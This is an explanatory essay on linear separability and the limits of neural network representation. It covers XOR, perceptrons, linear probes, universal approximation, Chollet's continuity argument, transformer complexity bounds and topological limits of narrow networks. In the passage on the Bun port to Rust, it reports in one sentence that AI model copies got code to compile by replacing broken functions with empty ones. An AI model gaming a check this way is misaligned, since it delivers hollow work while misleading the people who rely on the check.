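# Linear separability in neural networks, and what it implies about the limits of what they can represent

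## Linear separability, and how a hidden layer creates it

Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them, with each set entirely on its own side. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Linear separability matters for neural networks because the last step of most of them is linear. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, for example, turns each photograph into a list of numbers, transforms that list in one or more steps, and then applies a flat boundary to the result. If no flat boundary divides the final cat lists from the final dog lists, the network gets some photographs wrong. People often describe the earlier steps as moving the points around until a flat boundary can separate them.

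### Layers and representations

A feedforward network is a chain of functions, for example f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), and each function is a layer. A typical layer takes a vector x and computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each entry of the result. Training adjusts W and b. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* recommends the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the default activation function. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

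An input's representation at a layer is the vector that the layer produces for it. Each entry is the output of one unit, and the number of units is the layer's width, so a representation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because training examples specify what the output layer should produce but not what the earlier layers should do.

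The readout is the final linear map, which turns the last hidden representation into one score per class. The difference between any two scores is also a linear function of that representation, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in the representation space, even if it is curved in the input space. Only the activation functions can produce that curvature, because without them two consecutive layers would compute W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, and the whole network would reduce to one linear map.

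Language models need a little more vocabulary. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the candidate to come next. Most current ones are transformers, a design in which each token starts out as a vector, its embedding, and each layer adds something to that vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two steps, leaving out a normalisation that real models also apply:

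x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feedforward block works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running total that starts as the token's embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A final linear map, the unembedding, turns it into next-token scores and so serves as the readout. When researchers refer to a language model's representation of a token at some layer, they usually mean the residual stream at that position and depth.

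### The definition, and two ways to test it

Points x₁, …, xₙ, each labelled +1 or −1, are linearly separable if there exist a vector w and a number b such that w·xᵢ + b > 0 for every point labelled +1 and w·xᵢ + b < 0 for every point labelled −1. The separating hyperplane is the set where w·x + b = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to it, and b shifts it towards or away from the origin. A rule that classifies points by the sign of w·x + b is a linear classifier.

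For finite sets, there is an equivalent test based on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them (in the plane, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them). *On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017) states that two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) gives a short proof. If a hyperplane separates the sets, each side of it is convex, so each hull stays on its own side and the hulls cannot meet. Conversely, suppose the hulls do not meet, and let p and q be the closest pair of points with p in one hull and q in the other. The hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment pq then separates the hulls. If p's hull reached this hyperplane at some point r, a short step from p towards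 r would stay in the hull and be closer to q, so p and q would not be the closest pair. The same argument applies to q's hull.

Computing convex hulls becomes very slow in many dimensions, so in practice one uses a linear-programming solver to check whether any w and b satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for all i, where yᵢ is the label. (Using 1 instead of 0 doesn't change the answer, since one can scale w and b up together.) The solver either returns a separating hyperplane or proves that none exists. A failed attempt to train a linear classifier proves much less, because it might have succeeded with more steps.

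*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) applies this test directly to images, without a network. MNIST is a standard benchmark of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and informal sources had long disagreed about whether it is linearly separable. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. In the 60,000 training images, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are linearly separable. The seven that are not include 4 and 9, 3 and 8, and 3 and 5. In the 10,000 test images, all 45 pairs are separable. When each digit is instead compared with all the others combined, no digit is separable in the training set and seven are separable in the test set.

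Whether MNIST is linearly separable depends on which points and labels are meant, because separability is a property of a set of points together with a labelling. Saying that a network's representations are separable likewise means little without specifying the layer, inputs and labels. The number of points also matters. Adding points can destroy separability but never create it, and Hajnal attributes the test set's clean result to its small size. More dimensions make separation easier, and with enough of them for the number of points, a hyperplane exists for almost any labelling, sensible or not.

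### XOR

Exclusive or (XOR) is the smallest interesting example of a function that is not linearly separable. It takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so the points (0,1) and (1,0) are labeled 1, and (0,0) and (1,1) are labeled 0.

Suppose a line separated them, with the positive side for label 1. Then all of these would hold:

- b < 0, from (0,0)
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, from (1,1)
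- w₁ + b > 0, from (1,0)
- w₂ + b > 0, from (0,1)

The first two add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, and the last two add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. These contradict each other, so no such line exists. Swapping the sides reverses every sign and gives the same contradiction. The hull test shows this more quickly, since each class's hull is a diagonal of the unit square and the diagonals cross at (½, ½). A linear model that minimises squared error on these points outputs ½ for all four, so it does not distinguish the two classes.

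Now add a hidden layer of two units, with the weights that *Deep Feedforward Networks* uses:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | XOR | Before ReLU | After ReLU (h₁, h₂) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The rule h₁ − 2h₂ > 0.5 is linear in h₁ and h₂ and classifies all four inputs correctly. As the column before ReLU shows, the linear part of the layer maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, but it also puts all the points on one straight line, where the labels run 0, 1, 0. No hyperplane can separate the middle point from both ends. ReLU then changes one number in the table, from −1 to 0. This moves one point off the line, so the three distinct points form a triangle, and a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle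 from the other two.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, take another approach. They keep both inputs and add one hidden unit h that switches on only when both inputs are 1. The four points become (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), and the rule x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5 separates the two classes. All four points stay distinct, and the extra dimension moves (1,1) out of the plane that contains the other three.

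*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) extends the same idea to whole regions of points. Layers stretch and bend the regions until a hyperplane can separate them, though the regions' topology can make this impossible when the layers are too narrow.

### From the perceptron to trained hidden layers

The XOR network above uses hand-chosen weights. For much of the field's early history, the hard problem was how a network could learn such weights itself.

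In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) began with questions about the brain, including in what form it stores information and how that information influences recognition and behaviour. In its simplest form, the perceptron is one unit that outputs 1 when w·x + b is positive, with a learning rule that adjusts the weights after each mistake. The rule finds a separating hyperplane in a finite number of steps if one exists, and otherwise keeps making corrections forever. Since nobody knows beforehand how many steps a separable problem will take, a long run without success doesn't show that the data are inseparable.

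Much of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 critique, the book *Perceptrons*, concerned machines whose first-layer units each receive only part of the input. They proved that such a machine cannot compute parity, meaning whether the number of active inputs is odd, unless at least one unit connects to every input. This argument was narrower and better than the usual summary of the book, which is that it showed a perceptron cannot compute XOR (parity with two inputs) and that a backlash against neural networks followed. As Rumelhart and colleagues recount, Minsky and Papert also noted that with enough hidden units, there is always a recoding of the inputs that supports any required mapping.

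Nobody had a learning rule for hidden units as dependable as the perceptron's. The training data give a target for each output unit, so its error can be calculated directly, but they give no targets for hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues calculated each hidden unit's error from the errors of the units it feeds into, weighted by the strength of the connections, and repeated this layer by layer from the output back towards the input. This is back-propagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus. Others had used similar methods in control engineering since the 1960s, and David Parker and Yann LeCun developed their own versions in 1985. The method needs derivatives, and a hard threshold has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, so Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used a smooth S-shaped function instead.

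Adding hidden units removes the guarantee that training will find the best weights. For linear units without a hidden layer, the error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so going downhill leads to the minimum. With hidden units, the error surface can have local minima where training gets stuck. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this made no difference in a wide variety of their simulated tasks. From then on, training could produce a representation in which the classes are linearly separable, so a designer no longer had to supply one.

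### Linear probes

With two hidden units, one can plot the points and see whether a line separates the classes. For networks with thousands of units, researchers usually use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the network's representations, after the network itself has been trained, to predict a chosen property of the input. Such a property is called a feature. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

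To build a linear probe, researchers run a set of inputs through the trained network, record the representation h of each input at the layer of interest, and pair it with the correct label. They then fit softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities, by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability on the correct label shrinks. Fitting changes only the probe's parameters, W and b, and leaves the network's weights fixed. Because the probe is linear, the fitting problem is convex, so it has none of the suboptimal local minima that can trap the training of hidden layers. The labels can differ from those the network learned to predict. For example, researchers can train an image classifier on objects and then probe it for something else.

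A probe's accuracy counts only on inputs it did not see in training. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many input dimensions may overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless. They faced this risk with Inception v3, an image classifier whose early layers output a few million numbers per image, so they gave each probe a random thousand of them.

The method has changed little in ten years. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into the internal state of a language model, OLMo 3, and trains a nine-way linear classifier to identify the sentence from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed while the classifier trains. In the part that follows the model through its training, the study splits the data by passage, so that the probe cannot score well just by recognising passages from its own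 training data.

A feature is linearly decodable if a probe predicts it accurately on new inputs. This is looser than linear separability because it allows some errors. A probe can be right 98% of the time about two classes that overlap slightly and that no hyperplane separates. It is also stricter, because the probe has to work on new inputs. In a representation with many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate a small training set perfectly by luck and then do no better than chance on other inputs. Papers often write "linearly separable" when what they measured is probe accuracy. Neither property shows that the network uses the feature, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) and Zhang and colleagues both stress that probing only measures whether information is available in a representation.

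Only measurement can show whether trained networks make concepts separable, and at which layers, because training on class labels pushes only the last layer towards separability. Alain and Bengio point out that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. To know what this implies about the limits of what a network can represent, we also need to ask whether a network can represent a concept that no hyperplane picks out, and whether finding a hyperplane that does pick out a concept is enough to show that the network has it.

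## Whether a linear last layer limits what a network can compute

A network with a linear readout can classify every input correctly only if its last hidden layer makes the classes linearly separable. This requirement follows from algebra. It doesn't limit the whole network to concepts simple enough for a flat boundary, because the earlier layers can make almost any classes linearly separable. The best-supported limit on a single pass comes from the small number of sequential steps the network can take.

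### What correct answers force

Let h be the last hidden representation of an input, and let the readout give class k the score wₖ·h + bₖ. The network answers with the class that has the highest score, so it ranks class i above class j exactly when

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0

If the network classifies every input from classes i and j correctly, the hyperplane where the two classes' scores are equal has all the representations of class i on one side and all those of class j on the other. In a network with perfect accuracy, every pair of output classes is therefore linearly separable in the last hidden layer.

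A network with a linear last layer can classify every example correctly even if some class isn't linearly separable from all the others together. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single unit, three classes are at h = −1, 0 and 1, and their scores are −h, 0.5 and h. Each class has the highest score at its own point, so the network makes no mistakes. But no threshold on h separates the middle class from the other two, just as no hyperplane separates any one digit from all the rest in the raw MNIST training images.

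Other concepts can fail to be separable even when the network's answers determine them completely. For example, a digit classifier could have two units in its last hidden layer and place the digits 0 to 9 in order at the corners of a regular ten-sided polygon centred on the origin. If each digit's readout vector is its own corner, the score wₖ·h is largest for the correct digit, and the classifier is perfect. The even digits occupy every other corner, so their convex hull is a pentagon around the centre, and so is the hull of the odd digits. These hulls overlap, so no line separates even digits from odd ones. With more dimensions, the ten points could be arranged so that a hyperplane separates them by parity, but classifying the digits correctly doesn't require this.

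The constraint is even weaker for a classifier that makes errors. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, the argument applies only to those 98% of inputs, and each of the rest lies on the wrong side of at least one of the readout's boundaries. The argument also applies only to the last layer, so a deep network's classes could fail to be linearly separable in every layer before it.

A language model's output classes are tokens, and often several next tokens would be acceptable. Its readout separates, for example, the contexts after which it ranks "Paris" first from those after which it ranks "London" first. This doesn't show whether the model's representations separate true sentences from false ones, or polite requests from rude ones.

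*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* includes a small experiment on how much accuracy a network loses by using a flat boundary. Its author suspected that linear separability may be too much to demand of a network. He took MNIST classifiers with a 1% test error, removed the readout, and labelled each image by the training images with the nearest representations. This rule, which can draw curved boundaries, lowered the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, even though training had shaped the representations for a linear readout. Networks trained for nearest-neighbour classification from the start had 4 to 5% error at best, though he had put little effort into tuning them.

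### Universal approximation

A network with one hidden layer of N units and a linear readout with a single output computes

F(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

where σ is the activation function. The universal approximation theorem concerns functions of this form. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε > 0. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then some choice of N and of the weights makes F(x) differ from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. George Cybenko proved a version for S-shaped activation functions in 1989, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved one that covers every continuous non-polynomial function, including ReLU, in 1993.

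With one input it is easy to see why the theorem holds. To approximate x² between 0 and 1, use ten ReLU units:

F(x) = 0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.2 [ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + ReLU(x − 0.9)]

Each unit outputs zero until x reaches its threshold and then rises in a straight line. Their weighted sum is a chain of ten straight pieces, and all the bends between them come from the hidden units. The chain meets the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and between those points F is at most 0.0025 too high. More units give shorter pieces and a smaller error.

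The theorem implies that a hidden layer can make two classes linearly separable whenever they fill closed, bounded regions with no point in common, even if the regions curl tightly around each other. Some continuous function equals +1 on one region and −1 on the other. By the theorem, a network can stay within ½ of this function on both regions, so its output is positive on the first class and negative on the second. Because that output is a linear function of the hidden representation, the two classes are linearly separable in that representation. A linear readout therefore does not by itself prevent a network from separating such classes or from approximating any given continuous function.

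The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It gives no useful upper bound on N, which may be extremely large, and it does not guarantee that training will find the weights. It also does not constrain F outside the chosen region. A layer with too few units can fail to approximate the target function whatever its weights are, but this limit comes from the layer's width, and adding enough units removes it.

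### Chollet's argument from continuity

A more serious case for a limit on what networks can represent came from François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. He made it in May 2017 in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras Blog. It has four steps:

1. Each layer applies a simple, continuous geometric transformation, and a network is a chain of them. Training by gradient descent requires this, because it needs derivatives.
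2. Such a chain can only map one data manifold onto another. (A data manifold is the curved region that a kind of data occupies in its space.) Even that works only where a learnable continuous map exists and the training examples cover it densely.
3. Most programs don't fit this description. Either no network of practical size computes them, or training could not find it, or suitable data do not exist.
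4. Programming, the scientific method, long-term planning and algorithmic manipulation of data all call for such programs.

Chollet concluded that these abilities were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them", and that stacking more layers would help only superficially. His claim is about the whole chain of layers and does not depend on the last layer being linear.

As another example, he wrote that one could not train a deep learning model to read a product description and generate the codebase. This would be so even with hundreds of thousands or even millions of descriptions written by product managers, each paired with the source code that engineers had written to meet it.

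### What has happened since

Language models now routinely write programs from written requests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large and well-documented example. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had many copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

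The copies worked in loops: one wrote code, at least two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. Their first check of the whole program found about 16,000 compiler errors. After fixing these, they worked through the failures in Bun's existing test suite until it passed on all six platforms. Sumner works at Anthropic, but there is outside evidence that the Rust version is in use. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found convincing signs that it runs on that version.

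The port differs from Chollet's test case because the old code specified what the new code should do far more precisely than any product description could, and the tests, with a million assertions, caught mistakes. Sumner also supervised throughout, and he had to change the instructions after the models got code to compile by replacing the broken functions with empty ones. But Chollet's claim covered anything that requires reasoning, with programming as the first example, and a port of this size requires a lot of reasoning. Mathematics offers similar evidence. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about graphs.

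Chollet still thinks deep learning has a basic weakness, which he now says is dealing with novelty. In a later edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes models as large curves fitted to data. He argues that such a curve can only store information, and that what it stores stays fixed because the parameters stop changing when training ends. This develops another part of the 2017 post, where he wrote that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. According to The Decoder, he favours a system in which deep learning extracts reusable pieces of program from data and suggests promising combinations, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program for each new problem.

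He also devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure how well a system handles puzzles unlike any it has seen. The third version puts a model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same reasoning effort, it scored 98.6% when the test software preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had found the same weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled with those two changes. So these models are bad at learning a new game when they lose their earlier reasoning.

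The high score counts against the claim that frozen parameters prevent adaptation. A model can learn a game's rules without changing its parameters if it carries its earlier text and reasoning forward, because what it has learned is kept there. But some details support Chollet's view that a system needs symbolic programs. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its state, which is close to such a program. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also credits symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test for progress on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the winning competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

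### Which premise fails

Continuity excludes much less than Chollet assumes in his third step, because text is discrete. There are finitely many strings up to any given length, and if each has its own point in the input space, a continuous function can take any values on those points. So for inputs of bounded length, every program that gives a definite output agrees with some continuous function, and by the universal approximation theorem, some network approximates that function closely enough to reproduce the program's output. That network might be too large to build, which is why Chollet specified a practical size.

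But some programs need only small networks, including sorting, which Chollet names as an example. The smaller of two numbers a and b is b − ReLU(b − a), and the larger is a + ReLU(b − a). These formulas give a step that puts two numbers in order, and nine such steps in a fixed arrangement sort any five numbers. The resulting network is continuous and gives exactly the right answer even on lists nobody has tried. Chollet said that *learning* to sort is very hard for a network. That may have been true in 2017, but it is a claim about training and doesn't follow from geometry.

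His first step is accurate for a single pass through the layers, but not for a language model generating text. After each pass, the model selects one token, appends it to the text, and runs again. A tiny change in two nearly equal scores can switch the chosen token and give the next pass a different input, so the whole process is not a continuous map. The number of passes can also grow with the difficulty of the problem. Sumner's port took an enormous number of passes, with a compiler and a test suite supplying new input along the way.

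Chollet's prediction fails even if he was writing only about a single pass and everything achieved since has come from running passes in a loop, because the model inside the loop is still a chain of continuous layers trained by gradient descent. Still, the distinction between one pass and many has some merit, and complexity theory partly answers what a single pass cannot do.

### One pass compared with many

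*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results about transformers that read a string and answer yes or no. The number of layers and attention heads stays fixed while the input length n grows. Each number inside the model has about log n bits of precision, because unlimited precision would be unrealistic and a constant number of bits would be too few to spread attention evenly over a long input.

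A network's computing power can be measured against TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of logic gates can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows polynomially with the input length n. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All but NOT can take any number of inputs. The class P, which contains the problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in polynomial time, appears to be much larger.

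A transformer that answers after one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit, using majority gates to compute attention's averages over up to n positions. Each layer becomes a circuit of constant depth, and since the number of layers is fixed, the total depth is also constant.

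Intermediate tokens change the result. Precision is about log n bits throughout the table. "Average-hard" attention divides its weight equally among the positions that tie for the highest score, while softmax attention, which real models use, gives every position some weight.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax or average-hard |
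| About log n | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax |
| About n | Only problems solvable in time of order n² | Average-hard |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P | Average-hard |

The proof of the result for P uses a transformer to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each new token records one step of the machine. The transformer has no tape, so to find the symbol at the current position, it adds up all the recorded moves to get the position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote. Conversely, a transformer limited to polynomially many passes cannot solve problems outside P, because each pass takes polynomial time.

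Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain the gain in terms of serial steps. In one pass, the network's depth limits how many computations can each depend on the one before. Writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to T. One of their examples is composing permutations of five objects, such as tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles. Most researchers conjecture that this problem lies outside TC⁰, but a model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle only has to work out one shuffle at a time, which is easy.

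Whether a single pass is weaker depends on the assumptions. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question, so the upper bound alone doesn't prove that any problem in P is too hard for a single pass. With a constant number of bits per number, however, a single pass is provably weaker. It stays within AC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates, so it cannot decide for inputs of every length whether most of the bits are 1. Li and colleagues show that polynomially many intermediate tokens make such transformers strictly more powerful. All of these results concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas a real model has a maximum input length, and they do not identify any particular input on which it must fail.

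None of this depends on linear separability. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's definitions, the transformer uses the same linear readout to turn its last vector into a yes or no whether or not it has produced intermediate tokens, yet producing them expands the set of problems it can solve from TC⁰ to P. Replacing the readout with a small nonlinear network would not lift the single-pass bound, because a few more layers still leave the depth constant. More steps in sequence do help, and they need not be written as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites results on looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly on their internal vectors. In the same number of iterations, they can carry out every deterministic computation that a model can do by writing tokens.

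These theorems establish which computations a transformer can perform with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, caution that the positive results don't show that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. The upper bounds do apply to trained models, since training only selects one of the possible settings. Experiments on trained models therefore have to settle Chollet's remaining doubts, which are about learning and novelty.

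## When a network is too narrow to separate the classes

The universal approximation theorem assumes that a layer can have as many units as necessary. If the width is fixed, some pairs of classes stay inseparable no matter how many layers the network has. The simplest example is a disc inside a ring.

### A disc inside a ring

In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Christopher Olah considers two classes of points in the plane. The disc contains the points less than 1/3 from the origin, and the ring contains those between 2/3 and 1 from it. Olah proves that a network with at most two tanh units per layer cannot classify all these points correctly, at any depth. (Tanh is a smooth S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1.) Each layer computes tanh(Wx + b), so there are two cases:

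- If W is invertible, the layer is a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It can stretch and bend the plane, but it cannot tear it or put two points in the same place. The image of the ring therefore still surrounds the image of the disc, and no line has one of them entirely on each side.
- If W is singular, it flattens the plane onto a line or a point, and all points along a certain direction land together. A line in that direction through any point of the disc also hits the ring, because the ring surrounds the disc. So a disc point and a ring point merge, and no later layer can tell them apart.

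Adding more layers doesn't help, because the ring keeps surrounding the disc until some layer has a singular weight matrix, and that layer mixes the classes. When Olah trained a network with one hidden layer of two units on this problem, its accuracy stalled at about 80%.

The classes can be separated in three dimensions. If each point gets the extra coordinate |x|², its squared distance from the origin, the horizontal plane at height 1/4 separates them, because |x|² is below 1/9 on the disc and above 4/9 on the ring. Three ReLU units also work. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be unit vectors at 120° to each other, and let hᵢ = ReLU(nᵢ·x). The sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ lies between 0.866|x| and |x|, so it is below 0.34 on the disc and above 0.57 on the ring. A readout with a threshold of 0.45 therefore classifies every point correctly.

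Olah's proof doesn't cover networks with two ReLU units per layer, because ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero and so has no inverse. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) cover this case in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*. They show that if no layer is wider than the input, and the activation is ReLU or any continuous, strictly monotone function, then every connected piece of the region assigned to a class extends to infinity. A width-2 network therefore cannot separate the disc from the ring around it, since the region it assigns to the disc must cross the ring. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) proves, similarly, that networks this narrow cannot approximate a function like |x|², which takes each positive value on a closed circle.

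### Linked circles

Classes can also be entangled without one surrounding the other, like two neighbouring rings of a chain, which mathematicians call the Hopf link. Olah suggested that separating such rings takes a fourth dimension. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, proved this for feedforward networks with monotone activations and showed which other designs avoid the problem.

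One example consists of two circles of radius 1 in three-dimensional space. The first, X, lies in the horizontal plane and is centred on the origin. The second, Y, stands upright, is centred on the point (1,0,0) and passes through the centre of X.

The linking number measures how many times one closed curve winds through another. We can find it here by filling in X with a flat disc and adding up Y's passes through it, counting +1 for one direction and −1 for the other. Y meets the plane of X at (0,0,0) and (2,0,0), and only the first point is inside the disc. So the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on which way we trace each circle.

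The general definition of the linking number uses the arrow (x − y)/|x − y|, which has length 1 and points from a point y on one curve towards a point x on the other. As x and y run around their curves, the arrow sweeps over a sphere, and the linking number is the net number of times it covers the sphere. If the curves move continuously without touching each other, the arrow also changes continuously, so the linking number, which is always a whole number, stays the same. This holds even if a curve passes through itself.

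### Why a narrow network cannot unlink them

Suppose a feedforward ReLU network takes three inputs, has at most three units in each layer, and makes the two circles linearly separable. The circles must stay disjoint at every layer, because two points that merge at one layer have identical representations at every later layer. Ren and Lim derive a contradiction from four facts.

1. Linearly separable curves have linking number 0. If a plane separates them, each curve can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other. The arrow between two fixed points never moves, so it covers the sphere zero times.

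2. An invertible affine map x ↦ Wx + b preserves the linking number, except that it reverses the sign if it includes a reflection.

3. ReLU preserves the linking number if it keeps the curves disjoint. Move every point x in a straight line to its output, so that at time t it is at (1 − t)x + t ReLU(x). Take x on one curve and y on the other. They differ in some coordinate, say xᵢ < yᵢ. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ ReLU(yᵢ), and for every t < 1

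   (1 − t)xᵢ + t ReLU(xᵢ) < (1 − t)yᵢ + t ReLU(yᵢ)

   The two points therefore cannot collide before t = 1, and by assumption they don't collide at t = 1 either.

4. A singular affine map makes linked curves intersect. Such a map f ignores movement along some direction v. Suppose f(X) and f(Y) were disjoint, and slide Y along v. Its image doesn't change, so Y can never hit X, since a collision would put a point in both images. But after a long enough slide a plane separates the curves, so their linking number is 0. Sliding cannot have changed it, so the curves were not linked to begin with.

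The network cannot contain a singular layer, because such a layer would make the circles intersect. Every other operation leaves the linking number at 1 or −1, while linear separability requires 0. So no network this narrow can separate the circles, however many layers it has.

The proof uses only the fact that ReLU is continuous and monotone, so the result also holds for sigmoid, tanh and many other activations. It also extends to d dimensions, where shapes of dimensions m and n can have a nonzero linking number if m + n + 1 = d. In the plane, a point and a circle around it are linked in this sense, which gives another proof of the disc-and-ring result. Yang (2025) had proved a closely related theorem in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks based on topological degree*, using a different deformation in which negative coordinates shrink gradually to zero.

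### Folds, skip connections and extra width

Ren and Lim distinguish bending from folding. ReLU bends a line by flattening its negative part. The absolute value folds it, laying −x on top of x. Folding reverses the order of some numbers, so step 3 of the proof fails. To see how folds separate linked circles, start with (cos t, sin t, 0) and (0, 1 + cos s, sin s), which is the same link turned by 90°. Ren and Lim then apply these operations:

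1. Replace y with |y|. The first circle becomes (cos t, |sin t|, 0), and the second doesn't change.
2. Replace y with 1 − y. The curves are now (cos t, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and (0, −cos s, sin s).
3. Replace every coordinate with its absolute value. This gives (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and (0, |cos s|, |sin s|).

Since |cos t| + |sin t| is at least 1, y + z − x is at most 0 on the first curve and at least 1 on the second, so the plane y + z − x = ½ separates them. The first fold already unlinks the circles, because it turns the first circle into a half-circle traced from one end to the other and back, which can shrink along itself to a point.

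A ReLU network with skip connections can fold, because a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, this gives −3 + 6 = 3. Networks built this way are called residual networks, or ResNets, and transformers use the same kind of addition in the residual stream. Lin and Jegelka (2018) had already found this advantage in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*. On a disc-and-ring problem, their plain width-2 networks learned roughly the same wrong boundary at every depth they tried. ResNets with one hidden unit per block learned a boundary that enclosed the disc once they had at least two of these one-unit hidden layers.

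Some activation functions can fold the data themselves. As its input decreases from zero, GELU, which is common in transformers, dips slightly below zero and then rises back towards it. A linear map can shift the data into this dip. Attention can also approximate a fold. Ren and Lim feed one coordinate into an attention layer as two tokens with different position codes, and choose weights that make the output fall and then rise as the coordinate increases. This produces a smooth V-shaped curve near zero, which is enough for unlinking.

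The remaining option is to add one unit to each layer. A ReLU network of width d + 1 can approximate any continuous function of d inputs with a single output, so it can separate the classes without unlinking them in the original space.

### What narrow networks learn in practice

To test the theory, Ren and Lim sampled 6,000 points from two thickened linked rings, trained width-3 networks on 80% of them, and measured accuracy on the rest. They trained each design at each depth from 30 random starting points. Each cell below gives the mean accuracy, then the best, in per cent.

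| Depth | ReLU | GELU | ReLU with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3 / 92.8 | 89.3 / 92.9 | 97.5 / 100 |
| 5 | 77.1 / 92.5 | 90.0 / 100 | 98.5 / 100 |
| 8 | 63.1 / 92.6 | 91.1 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 |
| 12 | 57.7 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 100 | not run |
| 20 | 50.3 / 54.4 | 52.8 / 90.1 | not run |

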